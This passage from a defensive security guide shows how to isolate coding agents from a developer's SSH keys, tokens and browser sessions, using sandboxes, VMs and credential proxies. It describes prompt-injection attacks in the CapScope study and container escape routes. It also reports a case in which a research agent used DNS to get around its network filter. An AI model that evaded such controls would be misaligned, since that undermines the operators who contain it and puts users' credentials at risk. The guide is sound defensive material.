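The rule had a bug, but the alerts about Claude continued after the developer fixed it. Nobody seems to have confirmed the finding on another computer, and neither Anthropic nor Microsoft appears to have replied publicly. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes that browser as separate from the user's own, but doesn't address this case.

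A user can check whether Claude's built-in browser shares a profile with Edge without having to read any cookies. They log in to a harmless test account in Edge, then ask Claude to open the same site in its built-in browser. If the site shows the test account and they haven't imported any logins, the two browsers are probably sharing a profile.

### Setting up a separate browser

Dana can use Chrome DevTools for agents without connecting it to her own browser. By default, it starts Chrome with its own profile and keeps that profile between sessions. These settings, which go in the project's `.mcp.json`, make the profile temporary and limit which sites it can reach:

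```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "chrome-devtools": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "chrome-devtools-mcp@latest",
        "--isolated",
        "--allowedUrlPattern=http://localhost:3000/*",
        "--allowedUrlPattern=https://staging.shop.example/*",
        "--usageStatistics=false",
        "--performanceCrux=false"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The two addresses are examples for a local copy of the shop and its staging site. The site list needs Chrome 149 or later. If the shop loads scripts or images from other hosts, Dana may have to add those too. The last two options stop the server from collecting usage statistics and sending Google the page addresses from performance tests. Google lists both behaviors as on by default.

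`@latest` can download a new version of the package when the server starts. Dana should replace `latest` with a specific version number so that a malicious update doesn't reach her automatically.

She can then use the browser like this:

1. **Create test accounts with few rights.** For the checkout bug, she needs a test customer on the staging site with a fake payment card. If a task involves the shop's admin pages, she can add a staff account that can view orders but not change them. A task on GitHub needs a separate account that can reach only the relevant repository.
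2. **Check that the browser is separate.** She asks the agent to open GitHub's account settings. It should get a login page or an error, not her account.
3. **Test for local files.** Browsers can open files through addresses that start with `file://`, and the site list may not cover them. She recreates the decoy in `~/.ssh` and asks the agent to open it in the browser. If the browser shows the word `DECOY`, she shouldn't use this setup on untrusted pages.
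4. **Sign in only where the task requires it.** Dana types the test password in the browser window, not in the chat. She shouldn't use "Sign in with Google" with her own account, because that would log the browser in to Google too.
5. **Sign out and close the browser.** Signing out ends the session on the website, and closing the browser deletes the temporary profile. Screenshots and page text may remain in the agent's transcript.

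Sandboxed commands may be able to read the temporary profile while the browser is open, which is another reason to use only test accounts.

If Dana prefers an extension, she can install it in a new Chrome profile, as Tamasevicius recommends. She shouldn't sign in to Chrome itself there, because syncing could bring in her saved passwords and history. For remote debugging, a separate data directory is safer than a new profile, because one running copy of Chrome can have several profiles open.

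#### Browsers built into agent apps

The built-in browser in Claude Code's desktop app starts with a clean profile and no saved logins, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code now has a built-in browser*. The ChatGPT desktop app also keeps its built-in browser separate from Chrome. Users can clear that browser's cookies and logins in the settings, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

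These browsers can become logged in to real accounts over time. Cowork's browser remembers logins between sessions and can import cookies from the user's own browser. Anthropic's support page warns that every site on the import list starts selected, including banks and email, but Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* says those sites are left out unless the user chooses them. Dana can avoid importing these logins by skipping the import, or at least reduce the risk by checking every entry before confirming.

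#### Closing the routes to Dana's own browser

A separate browser doesn't help much if the agent can still control the normal one. Dana should turn off remote debugging in her normal Chrome, use `/chrome` to check that Claude Code isn't connected to it, and disable `computer-use` in `/mcp`. On a Mac, the Automation page in the Privacy & Security settings shows whether her terminal can control a browser.

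In OpenAI's desktop app, Settings > Computer use lists the apps and Chrome sites the user has allowed, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Dana should remove any she no longer needs.

### Tasks that need Dana's own logins

A browser without her accounts can't do everything:

| Task | Why the separate browser can't do it | What Dana can do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply to her email or edit a private document | It isn't logged in as her | Do it herself, or paste the relevant text into the chat |
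| Inspect a company dashboard behind single sign-on | The company may not provide test accounts | Ask for a read-only account, or download the data herself |
| Debug an error that appears only in her current session | The new profile doesn't have that session's state | Reproduce it on staging, or save the error messages |
| Use a page that depends on one of her browser extensions | The extension isn't installed | Install only that extension, if it needs no real account |

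Downloading the data by hand would have been enough for the Casa employee whose agent went looking for cookies. If the agent needs a record of network requests, Dana can use Chrome's developer tools to export a sanitised log, which leaves out cookies and login headers. She should still check the log for tokens in web addresses and page contents.

Sometimes the agent needs her own session, for example when a bug affects her account and nobody can reproduce it on staging. A browser extension is then usually a better choice than remote debugging, because she can limit it to one site. She should allow that site for the current task only, close other sensitive tabs and watch what the agent does. Anthropic strongly advises against using either its extension or Cowork's built-in browser for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. That would include the customer records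 in the shop's live order system.

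## Separating the whole agent from your credentials

Dana now has a sandbox for shell commands, permission rules for the file tools and a separate browser, but local MCP servers and hooks still run with her full access. To cover them too, she can run the whole agent, including everything it starts, in one environment that has no access to her SSH key or browser profile.

Anthropic says this isolation matters most when Claude works unattended or with fewer permission prompts. It also makes sense if Dana opens a repository she doesn't know, needs an MCP server she hasn't reviewed, or keeps a key to a production server on the same laptop. For a short session on her own code, with no local MCP servers, her existing protections are reasonable.

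The smallest change is to start Claude Code inside sandbox-runtime, the package its command sandbox uses. According to Anthropic, this applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks as to shell commands. But everything still runs under Dana's account, so a mistake in the path rules exposes her files again.

### Four places to run the agent

| Where the agent runs | What it can still reach | Set-up effort | What tends to break |
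| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second user account | Files that any account may read, servers on the same computer, the network | Low: create the account and install the tools again | Project folders shared between the two accounts |
| A container | Folders and variables Dana passes in, the network | Moderate: choose or build an image with the right tools | Desktop apps, Mac builds, Claude Code's own command sandbox |
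| A virtual machine | Shared folders, forwarded services, the network | Moderate, or low with a ready-made product | Tools that need the host's operating system or hardware |
| A cloud session | The repository, any secrets Dana uploads, whatever its GitHub connection allows | Low for a simple project, higher if it needs many services | Local databases, company-only servers, files she hasn't committed |

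#### A second user account

File modes didn't protect Dana's key earlier because the agent ran under her account. If she creates an account called `agent`, without administrator rights, and runs the coding agent under it, mode 600 on her key makes the operating system stop the agent's file tools, shell, hooks and local MCP servers from opening it.

Files with looser modes may stay readable. For example, if `~/.npmrc` has mode 644, any account that can enter Dana's home directory can read the token inside. `chmod 700 ~` keeps other ordinary accounts out of the whole directory.

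The two accounts also share the computer's local network ports. Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in small virtual machines, used to give git access to the agent's copy of a repository through a local port with no login. Version 0.54.0 replaced the port with a socket restricted to the user, and Docker (2026) warns that turning the port back on exposes the repository and its history to other local accounts.

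By default, Git also won't work in a repository that another account owns. It's easier to give each account its own clone and exchange commits through GitHub.

#### A container

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system. Files from Dana's home directory don't appear in the container unless she mounts or copies them there. An ordinary container can usually reach the whole internet, so Anthropic recommends running its development container with the firewall script it provides.

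Containers share the host's kernel, and the University of Cambridge notes that kernel bugs have let code escape from them. It considers a virtual machine a significantly stronger boundary because it has its own kernel. On macOS and Windows, Docker normally runs Linux containers in a virtual machine, but the virtual machine doesn't protect a folder Dana has mounted from her laptop.

Claude Code's command sandbox may fail to start inside an unprivileged container. The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting lets it start there but considerably weakens it, so Dana should use the setting only if the container alone gives enough protection.

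#### A virtual machine

In Docker Sandboxes, the agent has administrator rights and full control of its virtual machine, but according to Docker it can reach only what the user has shared from the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three options: sharing nothing, sharing the real project folder with write access, and using clone mode, in which the agent works on a private copy.

Clone mode is safer than sharing the real folder. If a malicious package changes a test script in Dana's real folder, the script runs with her full access the next time she runs the tests. In clone mode, the change stays in the virtual machine until she fetches it, so she can review it before running it. But clone mode also mounts the original repository read-only, which may expose an uncommitted `.env` file. She should move it out of the repository or test with a decoy.

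Two flaws in 2026 affected folder sharing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes how code in a Docker sandbox could write to a host directory the user had attached as read-only. In September, The Hacker News (2026) reported a more serious flaw, which let malicious code on a Mac escape the shared project folder and read or change files elsewhere on the host. The code had the rights of the account running the virtual machine, which for Dana would include access to her SSH key. If she had started the virtual machine from a second account, the attacker would have had only that account's rights.

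#### A cloud session

An agent on a provider's servers can't open Dana's key or cookies because they aren't on those servers. Docker offers a cloud version of its sandboxes that has the same isolation and policies and keeps working after the laptop shuts down, according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026).

Dana has to trust the provider with her code and any secrets she uploads. The session can also do anything its GitHub connection allows, so she should limit that connection to the shop's repository.

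### How convenient shortcuts undo the separation

Each of these shortcuts saves some set-up time and gives away much of the protection:

| Shortcut | What the agent gains | What to do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount the home directory | The SSH key, browser profile and most other credentials | Mount only the project, or use a clone |
| Forward the ssh-agent socket | Logins as Dana while her key is loaded | Use a key or token for one repository |
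| Share the Docker socket | Control of the host through Docker | Run a separate Docker service inside the virtual machine |
| Connect the agent to Dana's own Chrome | The accounts she is logged in to | Run a browser inside the boundary |

Mounting the home directory with write access is worse than mounting it read-only. Malicious code could add a line to `~/.zshrc` that would run outside the container when Dana next opens a terminal.

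If a program inside a container can reach Docker's socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`, it can use the socket to start a second container with the host's disk mounted and read your `~/.ssh` there. The first container's limits don't apply to the second. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because programs can still send requests through it. On Linux, adding the `agent` account to the `docker` group normally gives that account the same access.

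The ssh-agent forwarding in Docker Sandboxes is on by default, although kits in the newest format have to request it, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. (A kit is a package that sets up an agent and its tools.) Dana can turn forwarding off like this:

```
sbx settings set ssh.agentForwardingEnabled false
sbx daemon restart
```

In November 2026, Docker added an optional setting, `claude.chrome`, that lets Claude in a sandbox use the Claude in Chrome extension on the host. Turning it off blocks new connections, but Dana also has to end any browser session that is already open.

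Container images can leak secrets too. If Dana copies her project into an image, its `.env` file may go with it, and deleting the file in a later build step leaves it in an earlier layer. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 images containing decoy keys. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round of 100 images, bots used more than half of the Amazon cloud keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. Bots also emptied the accounts behind some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but nobody used the keys with restricted permissions to run up charges.

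After setting up any of these boundaries, Dana should repeat the decoy test from inside it. This time, hooks and local MCP servers should also fail to read the decoy. `ssh-add -l` should list no keys, and `docker ps` shouldn't show the containers running on her laptop.

### How a credential proxy works

An agent with no credentials at all can't open a pull request or contact its model provider. A credential proxy lets it use a token without holding one. For a GitHub token, the process looks like this:

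1. Dana stores the real token outside the sandbox and lists the hosts that may receive it, such as `api.github.com`.
2. Inside the sandbox, the variable `GH_TOKEN` contains a placeholder, a made-up value that GitHub wouldn't accept.
3. The agent runs a command that sends a request to GitHub with the placeholder in it.
4. The proxy intercepts the request and checks its destination against the token's list.
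5. If the host is on the list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. GitHub replies, and the proxy passes the reply back to the command.

If a malicious package sends the placeholder to its own server, the attacker gets a useless string. But the package can still send requests to GitHub through the proxy while the session lasts, so the proxy protects a token much as ssh-agent protects a key. Dana should therefore give the proxy a token with few permissions. Docker's instructions suggest using the existing `gh` login, which probably has too many.

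The proxy also has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to find the placeholder, because HTTPS normally hides everything except the name of the host. It ends the encrypted connection itself, using a certificate that programs in the sandbox trust, and opens a second connection to GitHub. The proxy can then read everything in both directions, and programs that accept only GitHub's own certificate stop working.

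This method works for tokens in web requests but not for SSH private keys. A private key never leaves the computer during a login, so the proxy has nothing to replace.

#### Masked credentials in Claude Code

Claude Code's command sandbox has its own credential proxy. Anthropic calls the feature masking, and Dana can use it without a container or virtual machine. This entry goes in the `sandbox` block of her settings:

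```json
"credentials": {
  "envVars": [
    {
      "name": "GH_TOKEN",
      "mode": "mask",
      "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"]
    }
  ]
}
```

She also has to add `api.github.com` to `allowedDomains` and turn on `network.tlsTerminate`, an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. If she forgets to turn on `network.tlsTerminate`, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects it, but nothing leaks. Leaving out `injectHosts` is riskier, because the proxy then inserts the real token in requests to every allowed host.

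If the same variable also has a `deny` entry, as `GITHUB_TOKEN` does in Dana's earlier configuration, `deny` takes precedence. Claude Code ignores `mask` entries in a repository's own settings, so a hostile repository can't use one to redirect her token.

Masking works differently for files:

| What Dana masks | Linux and WSL2 | macOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variable | Commands see a placeholder | Commands see a placeholder |
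| Credential file | Commands read a copy with a placeholder in it | Commands can't read the file, so tools that need it fail |

A Mac user can often put the token in a variable instead, but `gh` may still not work because it can fail to verify certificates inside the macOS sandbox. Anthropic's workaround is to run `gh` outside the sandbox, where it can use its real stored login and everything else Dana can access.

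A file entry can include a pattern that marks which part of the file is secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable on Linux. Dana should test the pattern by putting a dummy token in the file, asking Claude to print the file, and checking that a placeholder appears in the token's place. If she isn't sure the pattern will always match, `deny` is safer.

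Amazon cloud keys need different treatment because the client signs the request with the secret key instead of sending it. The proxy has to sign the request again with the real key, which only works if Dana masks both the access key ID and the secret key.

Masking covers only sandboxed commands. Hooks and local MCP servers can still get the real values, and the file tools need their own `Read` rules.

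#### Git in Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs each session on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy there that handles all git traffic. The session holds a limited credential that works only with this proxy. When the agent pushes, the proxy checks the credential and the push, including whether it goes to the branch set for the session, then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the push.

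Checking the push gives better protection than allowing all of `github.com`, which would include an attacker's repository.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Docker released a fix for CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in its credential proxy. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs had found that a third-party kit could send a user's API keys to a server the user had never approved. According to PCQuest, the flaw affected versions 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0.

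A kit lists the services it needs credentials for and the hosts that should receive those credentials. When a user approved these, Docker saved the list of hosts. But on later runs, Docker checked only that the user had approved the service, not that the host was on the saved list, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, which summarises a report by BleepingComputer.

Suppose Dana approves a kit that sends her Anthropic key to `api.anthropic.com`. An attacker takes over the kit and publishes an update that changes the destination to the attacker's server. The next time she uses the kit, the proxy inserts the real key and sends it there without asking her. The log shows an ordinary permitted connection and contains no reference to the key.

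The same faulty code handled credentials for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test Anthropic key, and the published findings don't show widespread theft. Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved hosts, with separate lists for API keys and for tokens obtained by logging in.

Anyone using Docker Sandboxes should update and review their third-party kits. If one of those kits changed while an affected version was installed, replacing the keys is safer than relying on the logs, because the logs can't show whether a key leaked.

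The virtual machine worked as designed, but the attack didn't need to escape from it. Once a proxy holds the credentials, their safety depends on the proxy's code and on whoever writes its rules, including in later updates. A mistake in either can expose every token the proxy manages. Giving each token few permissions and a short life limits the damage if the proxy fails.

### Three research designs from 2026

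#### CapScope: separate rights for each agent session

Many coding agents hand parts of a task to helper agents, which usually share the same rights. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope to give each helper only the rights its part requires. Before the agent opens any project files, a separate model call predicts which rights the task will need from the user's request and the file names. CapScope sets these as the upper limit, gives each helper a smaller set, and checks every tool call against that helper's set.

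If Dana asks for a test to be fixed, one helper is allowed to run the tests but not edit the code, while another is allowed to edit the code. An instruction injected into the test output reaches only the first helper, which can't make the edit.

Bouras and colleagues compared this with three simpler policies, using 75 runs for each:

| Policy | Injected actions that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
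| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the injected actions looked like normal project work. All three attacks that got past CapScope came through `AGENTS.md`. The test covered five small Python repairs and one model, so larger tasks could give different results.

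CapScope wouldn't protect Dana's SSH key by itself. It limits what the file tool can read, but commands such as `grep` can still read files elsewhere, and permitted tests can run any code in the project. The paper recommends combining CapScope with a sandbox.

#### Tracekit Box: a virtual machine with controlled exits

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each job in a small virtual machine with no network card. Every connection goes through a program on the host, which checks it and keeps a signed record. The virtual machine can't make its own DNS lookups. Ghosh cites a case OpenAI reported in September 2026 in which a research agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot because the network filter didn't cover DNS.

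The copy of the project inside the machine leaves out `.git` and common credential files, including `.env` files and SSH keys. The proxy inserts a real token only when the host matches exactly, and only in one specific part of the request. Changes come back as a patch, which the system checks file by file. The user must explicitly approve changes to sensitive files such as GitHub workflows.

All 13 end-to-end checks passed. In one, the proxy replaced a placeholder with the real value for the approved host, and in another it blocked a request that carried the placeholder in a different header. Automated tests with malformed input found nine bugs, which Ghosh fixed. The most serious bug, much like the Docker flaw, could have sent a real token to another site while the record named only the approved host.

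Nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent that is trying to escape. It also doesn't control what the agent sends to a permitted host, and some hosts can pass data on. For example, the Go language's package service fetches from addresses its users choose. Tracekit Box doesn't support SSH connections and needs a Linux host, or a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. Its control program accepts commands from any process under the same account, so if an agent manages these machines from the host, Ghosh advises running it under a different user.

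#### Agent Authenticator: credentials tied to hardware

*Agent Authenticator* would replace copyable tokens with keys in the computer's security chip, one for each agent and service. Dana would use her passkey to sign a mandate listing the permitted services, the permitted actions and an expiry date. For a risky action, such as publishing a package, she would get a request on her phone to approve only that action. The program running the agent, not the model, would identify the connected site to the signing program, so an injected instruction couldn't obtain a login for a fake site.

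According to the proposal, this would have blocked the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm, but that is an untested judgement, and there is no full implementation to measure. An attacker could still misuse anything the mandate allows. Most desktop systems also can't prove which program requested a signature, and people may approve requests without reading them. Services would have to accept the new credentials before Dana could stop using ordinary tokens.

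### Choosing a setup

Dana belongs in the second row of this table because her SSH key gives access to the shop's live server. A hobbyist can move down a row for unattended work or unfamiliar code.

| User | Where the agent runs | Credentials it can use | What to keep checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist with no production access | The command sandbox with the home directory hidden, or a second account if local MCP servers or hooks are needed | None for git; the user pushes by hand | Repeat the decoy test after updates |
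| Professional with production access | A virtual machine in clone mode with ssh-agent forwarding off, or a cloud session | A short-lived token for one repository, through a proxy; no production credentials | Install security updates quickly and review changes before running them on the host |
| Company fleet | Centrally managed virtual machines or cloud sessions, with locked settings on laptops | Separate, short-lived tokens for each job, which administrators can revoke | Approve kits and their updates, watch for unusual token use, and give Windows users WSL2 or a virtual machine |
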